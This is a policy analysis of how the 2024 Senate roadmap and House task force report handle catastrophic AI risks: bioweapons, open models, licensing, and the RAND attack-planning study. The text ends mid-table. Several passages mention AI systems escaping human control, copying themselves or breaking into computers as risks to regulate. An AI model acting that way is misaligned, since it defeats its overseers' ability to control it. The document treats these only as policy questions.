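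The senators are less hesitant about AGI in other countries. They ask committees to consider legislation to strengthen and sustain the intelligence agencies' monitoring of adversaries' AI development, including AGI.

The Senate roadmap says that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". It asks committees to consider advice from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, particularly on keeping adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons program. It focuses more on foreign programs than on individuals using chatbots.

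The roadmap's list of spending priorities is broader. It includes:

- work by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy to assess and reduce AI-enhanced CBRN threats;
- safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens;
- tools for evaluating models at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons;
- the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models.

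None of these items has its own dollar figure.

The roadmap also addresses powerful models that might reach an adversary. It asks committees to develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on these models. It also asks them to examine security mechanisms built into high-end AI chips, and whether the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, needs new powers.

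The most drastic idea in the roadmap is that some AI systems might have to be classified. The senators want a framework for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as secret, and they suggest the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data as a model. Restricted Data is a legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Applied to AI, the same approach could bar a company from selling a model it had already spent heavily to train.

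The Senate roadmap calls for three frameworks, covering export controls, classification and evaluation before release. All three depend on measuring how dangerous a model is, so a committee that developed good capability tests could use them in each.

The roadmap says much less about cyberattacks and loss of control than about weapons. The senators want legislation to strengthen the use of AI in American cyber capabilities, and standards for using AI in critical infrastructure, but they make no specific request about models that help attackers. They also make no request specifically about loss of control, although their requests on AGI and long-term risk could include it.

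### The eighth forum

The senators had heard far more specific proposals at their eighth AI Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023. The forum was originally called "Guarding against doomsday scenarios", but the roadmap gives it the same milder title as the safeguards chapter. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the original name among the topics that Chuck Schumer announced in June 2023, and several participants put it at the top of their written statements.

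The appendix by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists seventeen participants in the eighth forum. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who worry about extreme risks, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Aleksander Madry came from OpenAI and Jared Kaplan from Anthropic. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation were much more skeptical of extreme risks. Other participants included specialists in biosecurity and China, a union representative and the head of Boston Dynamics, which makes robots. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, contains written statements from fifteen of the seventeen.

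In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. His questions included whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI. He hoped to hear "specific policy solutions".

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic systems prove them safe before full training and deployment, much as drug companies must with medicines. He wanted a regulator to have an off-switch and to decide whether companies could openly release their most powerful models. He also favored using computing power as a first indicator of danger, since nobody knows what an advanced model can do until it is built.

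Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also put the burden of proof on developers, but conceded that "safe" was still too vague for a legal test. He proposed starting with a few "red lines", behaviors that are obviously unacceptable. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers, revealed classified information relevant to national security or defamed real people would have to come off the market immediately.

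Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, made the most sweeping requests. They included an office with power to license the development of frontier models, a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. As an interim step, Bourgon wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order already required developers to report the results of tests they ran, but it was unclear whether they had to run any. Bourgon pointed out that requiring companies only to report results gives them a reason not to test.

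Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared them to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But Omaar thought that policymakers couldn't tell which experts were right and had to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) anyway. Omaar proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, develop tests for signs of it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it.

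Of these ideas, Omaar's is probably the closest to the roadmap's AGI passage, though there is no evidence that the senators took it from that statement. Skeptics and people who fear extinction can both support defining AGI and studying its risks.

The roadmap omits or weakens most of the stronger proposals. It leaves out the burden of proof, the licensing office and the off-switch, and the nearest thing to them is its framework on when to require evaluations. Instead of adopting Russell's red line on classified information, the senators encourage intelligence, defense and energy officials to work with developers to keep models from leaking secrets. The roadmap calls for a look at the feasibility of on-chip security, but not for a chip registry. The senators came closer to Bourgon's call for more money to enforce export controls, as they wanted to fund staff and modern software for the Bureau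 of Industry and Security. Bengio's use of computing power as an indicator fits the passage on proxy metrics, though that passage names no metric.

The roadmap is also somewhat weaker than Schumer's own earlier conclusions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against short- and long-term risks. He also called research on alignment, or making AI systems follow people's intentions, key to reducing existential risk. Five months later, the roadmap's safeguards chapter offered companies encouragement instead of calling for enforcement, and its request for research on AI risks didn't mention alignment.

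In their summary of the forum, the senators say that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophe but mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. The senators were looking for consensus, so it was natural for them to keep research in the roadmap. Schumer told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. But in a written statement, Bourgon called human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment.

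### The framework from Romney, Reed, Moran and King

Another bipartisan group of senators had made a more specific proposal. On 16 April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the senators behind it a two-page framework solely on extreme risks.

*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) reproduces a letter in which King and his colleagues named four dangers: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online. They worried about a single tool that would collect this information and let non-experts get it by asking simple questions.

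The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), available in AGORA, would cover a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and it was either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Biden's executive order, and the government would review it regularly. No covered model existed yet, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from the Office of Senator Jack Reed.

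Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI, which would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Before release they would need a license, which would depend only on whether those safeguards were good enough. A low-risk model could get a license for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers.

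The four senators left open who would do all this and listed four options:

- a new coordinating body drawn from several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, which already had a standards institute and the export control bureau;
- the Energy Department, with its national laboratories and long experience of nuclear secrets;
- a new agency.

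Whichever they chose, the body would combine weapons and security specialists with AI scientists and engineers, and report to Congress on new risks.

The framework is much closer to a law than anything in the roadmap's risk passages, although it sets no penalties and isn't written as a bill. The roadmap includes neither its computing threshold nor its licensing system. The month between the two documents also left little time to negotiate, and the framework's sponsors were still accepting comments until 17 May, two days after the roadmap came out. They later turned the framework into a bill with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The bill would have placed a review office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office.

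The framework has weaknesses of its own. It would exempt any model below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations regardless of capability, including the customer service model in the example above and even models designed for bioengineering. It also addresses people's misuse of AI but not loss of control. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the effort but asked the senators to add that risk, since an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

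### What the roadmap left for others to decide

In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute tried to turn the roadmap's requests into policies Congress could enact. Its paper shows how many decisions the senators had left open, which makes it useful even to readers who dislike its proposals.

| Subject in the roadmap | What the institute proposed |
|---|---|
| When to require evaluation before release | When a model passes any one of several thresholds, for example 10²⁵ training operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens or a set score on a capability test |
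| Audits | Independent auditors whom the government employs or accredits, with power to block a release |
| Capability-based rules | A license before release, with the developer proving safety, and monitoring afterward |
| Who is in charge | A central federal authority, which could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department |
| Information sharing center | A duty on developers of advanced systems to give it documents about how they build and release them |
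| AI and bioweapons | Tests of the most powerful models in a secure facility, and a ban on training models on the most dangerous biological research |
| Export controls on AI | Passage of a House bill, the ENFORCE Act, with a change so that publishing a powerful model openly counts as exporting it |
| Security on chips | A requirement that advanced developers use chips that can prove their location and that someone can switch off in an emergency |

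The senators had asked committees to consider whether new or clearer standards were needed to hold AI developers accountable. The institute wanted strict liability for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, so that a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Strict liability already applies to some unusually dangerous activities, and the institute compared advanced AI to running a nuclear power plant. For models trained with between about 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could prove otherwise.

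The roadmap supports funding for CJADC2, a Pentagon system that would link information from all the armed services in one network, but does not address the risk of connecting it to nuclear launch systems. The institute also wanted Congress to require that those launch systems stay independent of the network.

Many of these choices would have divided the Senate working group, and some look wrong on their merits. One example is the threshold of 2 trillion training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, would cross it if its developer trained it on 3 trillion tokens. Under the six-operations rule, that training would take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seventieth of the institute's computing threshold. The developer would still need an independent audit and a license, because crossing any one threshold would be enough to require them. The institute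 did want lighter rules for less capable systems and offered its numbers only as examples, so a committee could have removed the token threshold and kept the rest.

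## What the House task force report says about extreme risks

The House report is almost nine times as long as the Senate roadmap, but it has no chapter on extreme risks. ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report* lists "Protect Against AI Risks and Harms" as one of the House report's seven principles. The members applied that principle mostly to everyday harms. Their main discussion of AI-assisted weapons is in a chapter on open and closed systems, which is largely about whether developers should be free to publish their models.

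The released version of the task force report has 273 pages, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), though early coverage gave its length as 250 or 253.

| Danger or subject | Where the House members put it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Chapter on open and closed systems | Six committees to examine the threat |
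| Autonomous weapons | National security chapter | Oversight by Congress |
| Nuclear launch | National security chapter | Human control of the decision |
| Biotechnology | Appendix IV | Future exploration |
| Export controls | Appendix IV | Future exploration |
| Critical infrastructure | Appendix IV | Future exploration |
| AI systems escaping human control | No chapter | No recommendation |

### The national security chapter

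The national security chapter, where a reader would probably look first for catastrophic risk, is about how the Defense Department uses AI. Its recommendations closest to that subject concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and human control over the launch of nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so Congress can oversee how the policy is applied even if it never changes the policy itself.

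The House members were also familiar with the risk of AI launching nuclear weapons. Ted Lieu, the task force's co-chair, had introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop an AI system from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In November 2024, a month before the House report came out, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could kill more people than almost anything else people fear from AI, so the members did not ignore catastrophe altogether.

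Keeping a human in charge of missile launches is a different problem from loss of control. The government can decide not to connect an AI system to its missiles and write that decision into law. Such a law would do little about a commercial model that acts against its developer's intentions, because the model would already be acting without permission.

### Why the members preferred to control materials

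The developer of a closed model, such as one that people can use only through a company's website, can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and fix weaknesses. Users of an open model can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall their copies. But open models let university researchers study how AI works and let small companies build products without depending on a large competitor.

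The House members wanted to keep those benefits. Their argument about CBRN weapons goes roughly like this:

1. An attacker needs physical materials and equipment as well as information.
2. The government can therefore block an attack by restricting the physical tools, even if a model makes the information easier to get.
3. Restrictions on models place a burden on developers, which only a "clear, demonstrable risk" would justify.
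4. The risk that counts is marginal risk, or what open models add to the danger that already exists.
5. There was limited evidence of such an added risk, so Congress had no good reason to restrict open models at the time.

Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) highlighted the "clear, demonstrable risk" standard on the day of the release. The phrase is probably the most important in the chapter because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. At the Senate's eighth forum, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked for the opposite, a requirement that developers prove their systems are safe.

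The argument from materials is strongest for nuclear weapons. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce and which governments guard closely. A terrorist group that got a perfect explanation of bomb design from a chatbot would still lack the most important ingredient.

Biological weapons are harder to control this way. Pathogens occur in nature, much of the equipment has ordinary medical uses, and companies make DNA to order. Those companies are an obvious place for a physical control because they can check orders against the sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious customers. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders, but no federal law required every company to screen. If Congress had followed the House members' reasoning, it might well have started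 by passing such a law.

Attackers may also be able to pay someone else to do the laboratory work. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) covers a June 2024 Department of Homeland Security report that the House chapter does not cite. Homeland Security officials found that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle. But they warned that cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments, could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention. These laboratories could screen their customers, so their warning is partly an argument for more physical controls. It also means the physical barrier might shrink at the same time as the information barrier.

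A person can have the right materials and correct instructions and still fail, because laboratory work takes practical skill. An experienced scientist knows why a culture died or which step to repeat. A model that answers such questions as they come up acts more like a tutor than a library, and that kind of help doesn't fit well into the distinction between information and materials. It makes physical controls more valuable, because they may be the last barrier left, but it also increases the model's contribution to the risk.

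The argument doesn't work for cyberattacks, since an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* credits the House members with a more targeted approach than broad licensing in this area: federal funding, legal "safe harbors" for people who look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, and risk management for specific misuses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. These measures could help, but none of them denies attackers something they need, as locking up uranium does.

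### The Commerce Department report

The House members drew much of their case on open models from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report the Commerce Department published in July 2024. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked the department to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the department's agency that advises the president on communications policy, wrote the report after collecting more than 300 public comments.

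The agency compared open models with closed models and with technology that people already had, such as search engines. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open models at that point or to rule out restricting them in the future.

It then recommended that the government prepare for the possibility that the answer would change, in three stages:

- Collect evidence, through research on dangerous capabilities and standards for audits and disclosure.
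- Evaluate the evidence against indicators and thresholds that officials choose in advance.
- Act if a model crosses a threshold, possibly by restricting access to its weights.

That is more demanding than ordinary monitoring, because the government would need specialists, access to models and an idea of which results would be concerning. The House members adopted the agency's conclusion and its advice to keep watching, but they did not give Congress a threshold of their own.

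### How a marginal risk test works

The reasoning behind marginal risk is sensible, because banning a model that only repeats what is in a library book won't make anyone safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that anyone who warns about open models should identify a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, and then show what risk open models add. It says the analysis should also cover how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state its own assumptions. Much of the early alarm about open models skipped most of these steps.

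In its simplest form, the calculation is:

marginal risk = (chance of an attack with the model − chance without it) × harm from the attack

In a hypothetical example, terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, and publishing a new model's weights raises that chance to 1.2 in 1,000. The marginal risk of publication is 0.2 in 1,000 multiplied by 100,000 deaths, or 20 expected deaths a year.

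Suppose that attackers would have tricked even a closed version of the model into helping, raising the chance to 1.15 in 1,000. Publishing the weights then adds only 0.05 in 1,000, or 5 expected deaths a year. The other 15 expected deaths come from the model's existence, whether it is open or closed.

Both answers are correct, but they suggest different policies. The smaller number is the right one for deciding whether to restrict publication, while the larger one matters for deciding whether any developer should have to test such a model and add safeguards before release. The House members discussed CBRN weapons in a chapter on open models, so they mostly dealt with publication. They concluded that there was little evidence for restricting open models, but this leaves it unclear what they would want from the developer of a dangerous closed one.

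A marginal test can also miss a risk that builds up gradually. If each new model raises the chance of an attack by 10% compared with the model before it, the chance after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Yet no single release looks alarming, and each developer can point out that people already have something nearly as good. A regulator can avoid this by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with an internet search in 2022. But with a fixed baseline, the regulator may attribute to the newest model help that older ones already provide.

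### What would count as "clear, demonstrable"

Someone also has to produce the evidence, for example by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon, letting half of them use a model, and comparing the results. If 10 of 100 people succeeded with only the internet and 15 of 100 succeeded with the model, that would be a 50% increase, but a difference of five people could easily be luck. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and few laboratories could afford that for every new model.

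So a real increase in risk could go undemonstrated for some time. How much this matters depends on how strictly Congress reads "demonstrable." If it means that a well-designed test could reveal the danger, regulators could act before anyone gets hurt. If it requires that harm has already happened, the standard would be nearly useless for weapons that could kill thousands of people the first time someone uses them.

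Supporters of light regulation liked the report's emphasis on evidence. Among the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, praised the members for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. This is a reasonable standard, because without one like it, anyone who could imagine a disaster could demand that nearly any program be licensed.

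Mistakes with open models are permanent, so waiting for proof before acting is riskier for these models, which the House members were most reluctant to restrict. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing the best closed models and treating the results as a warning about open models that might soon match them, but only if someone has the access and authority to run the tests.

### What the chapter recommends

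The members made four recommendations on open and closed systems. In substance, Congress should:

- encourage innovation and competition in both open and closed models;
- concentrate on demonstrable harms and physical threats when it considers protections;
- have six House committees examine CBRN threats in light of what AI can do;
- continue to monitor the risks of open models.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the experts the task force heard from, was most pleased with the support for open models. He said on Lawfare's podcast that the members had opened the door to open source as "a key part of the American AI story".

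The request to the six committees is the House members' most direct response to catastrophic misuse. It is more precise than the senators' usual appeal to "relevant committees", but six is a lot of committees for one subject. None of them is required to act first or to produce a bill or report by a set date. A joint hearing, or a single lead committee with the other five contributing, would have been easier to follow up.

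The committees would have had plenty to examine. In April 2026, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) were still setting out a research agenda for the US military on this subject in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. They expect AI to improve the detection of attacks and decisions in a crisis, but also to enable more sophisticated or destabilizing weapons for both governments and non-state groups.

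### Evaluation and the AI Safety Institute

The chapter on research, development and standards covers tools that could supply the missing evidence. The House members supported technical standards that companies and agencies could share, and more research on how to evaluate AI systems. They favored the usual American approach, in which experts from industry and elsewhere agree on standards and companies adopt them voluntarily.

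Money for the general science of evaluation would also help with catastrophic risk, even though the chapter is mostly about scientific leadership. A test for dangerous biological knowledge has many of the same problems as a test for medical accuracy. In both cases, the model may have seen the questions during training, and a good score may not predict what happens when people use the system.

The US AI Safety Institute was the natural place to test the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, and the task force did not propose any authority to require testing.

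The task force's standard of proof depended heavily on cooperation from the companies that the standard protected. A restriction required a demonstrated risk, but demonstrating one required access to the model, which the developer could refuse. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order had offset this a little, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about five weeks after the House report came out.

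The members could have closed this gap without restricting any model. For example, they could have asked for a law that gave the institute access to models above some threshold, and waited for the results before deciding on restrictions. This would have burdened developers much less than a license, and it would have suited the members' preference for small steps.

### What Appendix IV leaves for later

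The House task force wrote in Appendix IV that "many issues of significant relevance to AI were not fully explored" and encouraged other members, committees and future Congresses to continue the work. The appendix lists biotechnology, export controls and critical infrastructure among the subjects for future exploration.

The task force weakened its argument about weapons by postponing biotechnology policy. Its members wanted the government to rely on physical controls. For biological weapons, Congress would have to work out most of those controls through biotechnology policy, which covers who may buy synthetic DNA, which laboratories must check their customers, and what equipment needs tracking. The task force could not cover everything in ten months, though, and a frank list of gaps is more useful than a few thin paragraphs on each.

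Export controls are also largely physical, since they can keep laboratory equipment, advanced chips and other goods from hostile governments. Critical infrastructure includes the power grids and water systems that a large cyberattack might target. The senators had at least made requests on all three subjects.

### Three criticisms from the Center for AI Policy

For all its praise of the House report, the Center for AI Policy had "serious reservations" about what it called the neglect of catastrophic risks. It made three specific claims:

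- The word "catastrophic" appears only once in 273 pages, in a footnote.
- The discussion of CBRN risks implicitly assumes that AI will never be able to coach rogue states or terrorists effectively in building such weapons.
- The members do not discuss the risk of advanced AI agents escaping human control.

The word count is the weakest of these criticisms, even if the count is accurate. The House members discussed catastrophes without using the word when they wrote about nuclear launch and CBRN weapons. The senators also left "catastrophic" out of their recommendations, yet they included a chapter on safeguards. At most, the count is evidence that the House members avoided the vocabulary of groups like the Center for AI Policy.

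The word "never" makes the claim about coaching too strong. If the members had assumed that AI could never help someone build a weapon, they would have had no reason to send the question to six committees or to keep monitoring open models. They also accepted that future systems might need a different approach.

A milder version of the claim seems right. The task force's current advice depends on AI adding little to what an attacker could already do, and its members did not explain what Congress should do if a model became good at coaching attackers. The Commerce Department's agency had at least described a process for detecting and responding to such a change.

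The report is most open to criticism on the risk of AI escaping human control. Its recommendations on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch concern how much authority the military gives its systems, and no recommendation addresses a system that takes actions nobody authorized. Research on evaluation could eventually help detect such behavior, but the members did not ask for it for that purpose.

The task force's members almost certainly knew about the subject. In May 2023 Lieu, its co-chair, had signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But 24 members from two parties had to agree on the report's text, so the omission probably reflects what the whole group would sign more than what Lieu believed.

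## Whether the reports gave catastrophic risk enough weight

Critics with very different worries counted words to show that Congress had neglected those worries. The Center for AI Policy found "catastrophic" only once in the House report, in a footnote. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found "bias" three times in the Senate roadmap, including twice in the appendix. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes Overton's statement among the twenty reactions it collects.

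"Enough weight" could mean enough space in the text, strong enough action, or attention in proportion to the evidence at the time. A word count measures only space, so it misses the strength of proposals such as the senators' idea of treating some AI models like nuclear secrets. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, objected to that idea and to the proposed export controls. He thought the senators had given too many provisions to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

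Both reports recommended only weak action. The senators asked committees to work out when testing should be compulsory, and the House members asked six committees to examine weapons. This caution extended beyond catastrophic risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" of any kind in the roadmap. Weak action may be the right response to weak evidence, so most of the dispute is about what the evidence justified.

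### The argument for more weight

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024) makes the fullest case that Congress gave catastrophic risk too little weight. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, cited warnings from leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies. He asked for a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration, that could write its own regulations.

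People who want early action usually start from the fact that some mistakes are permanent. Congress can repeal a bad testing law, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. The argument doesn't require a disaster to be likely. A precaution is worth its price if:

chance of disaster × share of the risk that the precaution removes × cost of disaster > cost of the precaution

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and compulsory testing would cost $1 billion a year and remove a quarter of the risk. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.4% a year. A licensing system that removed the same share of the risk but cost $50 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20% a year.

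These numbers are invented, and in 2024 nobody knew whether the true chance was above or below 0.4%. Still, they show that irreversible harm is a good argument for cheap precautions but a much weaker one for expensive ones. Someone could also use the formula to justify almost anything by imagining a bad enough disaster, so evidence about the probability still matters. Laws are also hard to undo, particularly when Congress rarely passes any on AI.

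The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as Ted Lieu. Their warnings deserve some credence because they invited regulation of their own products. But large companies can afford licenses more easily than smaller rivals can, so the warnings were not entirely against their interests. Other researchers, including Andrew Ng at the Senate's eighth forum, disagreed. The warnings gave Congress a good reason to investigate, but they didn't establish how large the risk was.

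Waiting for harm makes sense when small harms come before large ones. A regulator who learns of a dozen injuries from a faulty car part can order a recall. An engineered virus may cause a catastrophe without any smaller harm coming first. This seems the most convincing part of the case, but it doesn't show that a new agency is needed. Someone could accept it and still prefer to give the Commerce Department's testers a right of access to new models.

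### The argument that the weight was right

Business groups and supporters of light regulation mostly thought the House members had judged catastrophic risk well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby, said the findings closely matched its own call for "a sector-specific, risk-based approach". In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute welcomed the members' rejection of "AI doom" scenarios. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the Senate roadmap for avoiding "AI scaremongering" and for not proposing a single federal AI agency.

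History gives them some support. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, and those killed an average of 0.25 people each. However, such attacks may have been rare because the attackers lacked expertise, which a good model could supply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with botulinum toxin because its members didn't understand the bacterium that produces it.

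Chilson also complained that current methods of evaluating AI rely more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. The criticism is fair, but it applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones. If the tests in 2024 were poor, Congress knew less about the risk than either side suggested.

Some also worry that early rules burden people doing nothing dangerous. Fox News quoted JD Harriman, a lawyer who has done patent work for Apple and Pixar, on technologies "stifled by over-regulation" before anyone fully understood them. How much a safety rule would hold back innovation depends on who has to follow it. The framework from Mitt Romney and three other senators applied only to models larger than any that existed in April 2024, so it would have barely burdened universities and start-ups at first. A restriction on open models could burden them much more, because many of them build on models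 that others have published.

Existing law covers much of the conduct. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer are federal crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. But criminal law targets the attacker and is mostly enforced after the event. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media called the House members' approach "ex-post" for this reason and wanted safety requirements early in development. Her objection was mainly about everyday harms, but it is stronger for harms that no court could remedy.

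The House members' plan to strengthen existing regulators would not fill this gap for general-purpose models, which have no obvious regulator.

### The argument about present harms

Civil rights, labor and privacy groups thought the senators had neglected existing harms. On 20 May 2024, five days after the roadmap, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report", according to EPIC (2024). The report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), links to 206 sources under eleven headings, including racial justice, immigration, labor, surveillance, competition and climate change. None of its eleven demands mentions catastrophic risk, though one calls for adequate testing of AI systems.

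The groups criticized the process as much as the result. By their count, 41% of participants in the Senate's forums had ties to the technology industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. The groups also complained that the forum on national security included no critics of the technology used to police migrants.

In Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024), Chuck Schumer called the Senate's AI roadmap "balanced" between supporting innovation and reducing risk. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called it "scant on details", especially about guardrails. EPIC's *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) describes it as a roadmap for developing AI, not regulating it.

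These groups had the best evidence of any critics. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union cited tenant screening tools that attach one person's criminal or eviction record to someone with a similar name. In Miller and Hendrix's collection, Venzke said such errors affect Black and Latino people most. The errors easily meet the House members' standard of demonstrable harm, a standard Venzke later welcomed. Anyone who defends the light treatment of catastrophic risk because the evidence was thin should therefore want firm action on discrimination, for which the evidence was better. The senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about discrimination.

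Supporters of light regulation reply that discrimination is already illegal. It is, but an applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to sue, and Venzke wanted the law to require notice and audits. People worried about catastrophe reply instead that the best-documented harm isn't necessarily the largest one to expect. Neither reply shows that Congress was right to do little about present harms.

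Advocates for the two causes compete for hearings and for space in a bill, but they sometimes want the same law. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, asked for rules that make companies show their products are safe before releasing them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had told senators nearly the same thing at the eighth forum. The House members also postponed a subject important to each side in Appendix IV. These were biotechnology, which concerned people worried about weapons, and competition policy, which concerned Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty.

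They disagree more about corporate power. A license that only the richest companies could afford might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would strengthen the companies that the shadow report's signatories want to weaken.

Civil rights groups received the House report more warmly. Wiley thanked Lieu and Hakeem Jeffries for making sure members considered civil rights, and Access Now, a digital rights group, found the focus on discrimination encouraging. Both still asked for enforceable measures. The criticism that Congress overlooked present harms fits the Senate roadmap better, but there the senators gave the most space and money to innovation, not catastrophic risk. Overton counted the word "innovation" 28 times in the document.

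### The RAND experiment

In 2024 the best-known evidence on AI and biological weapons came from an experiment at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. The House members cited RAND's preliminary 2023 report. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, left the effect on real operations to future research. Mouton and colleagues published the final results in January 2024, eleven months before the House report.

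Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks, with no more than 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In one scenario they were a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and in another they were a private military company preparing for a war. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

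Each plan got a biological score and an operational score. The researchers combined them by taking the square root of their product, because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails. One team with model A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
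|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
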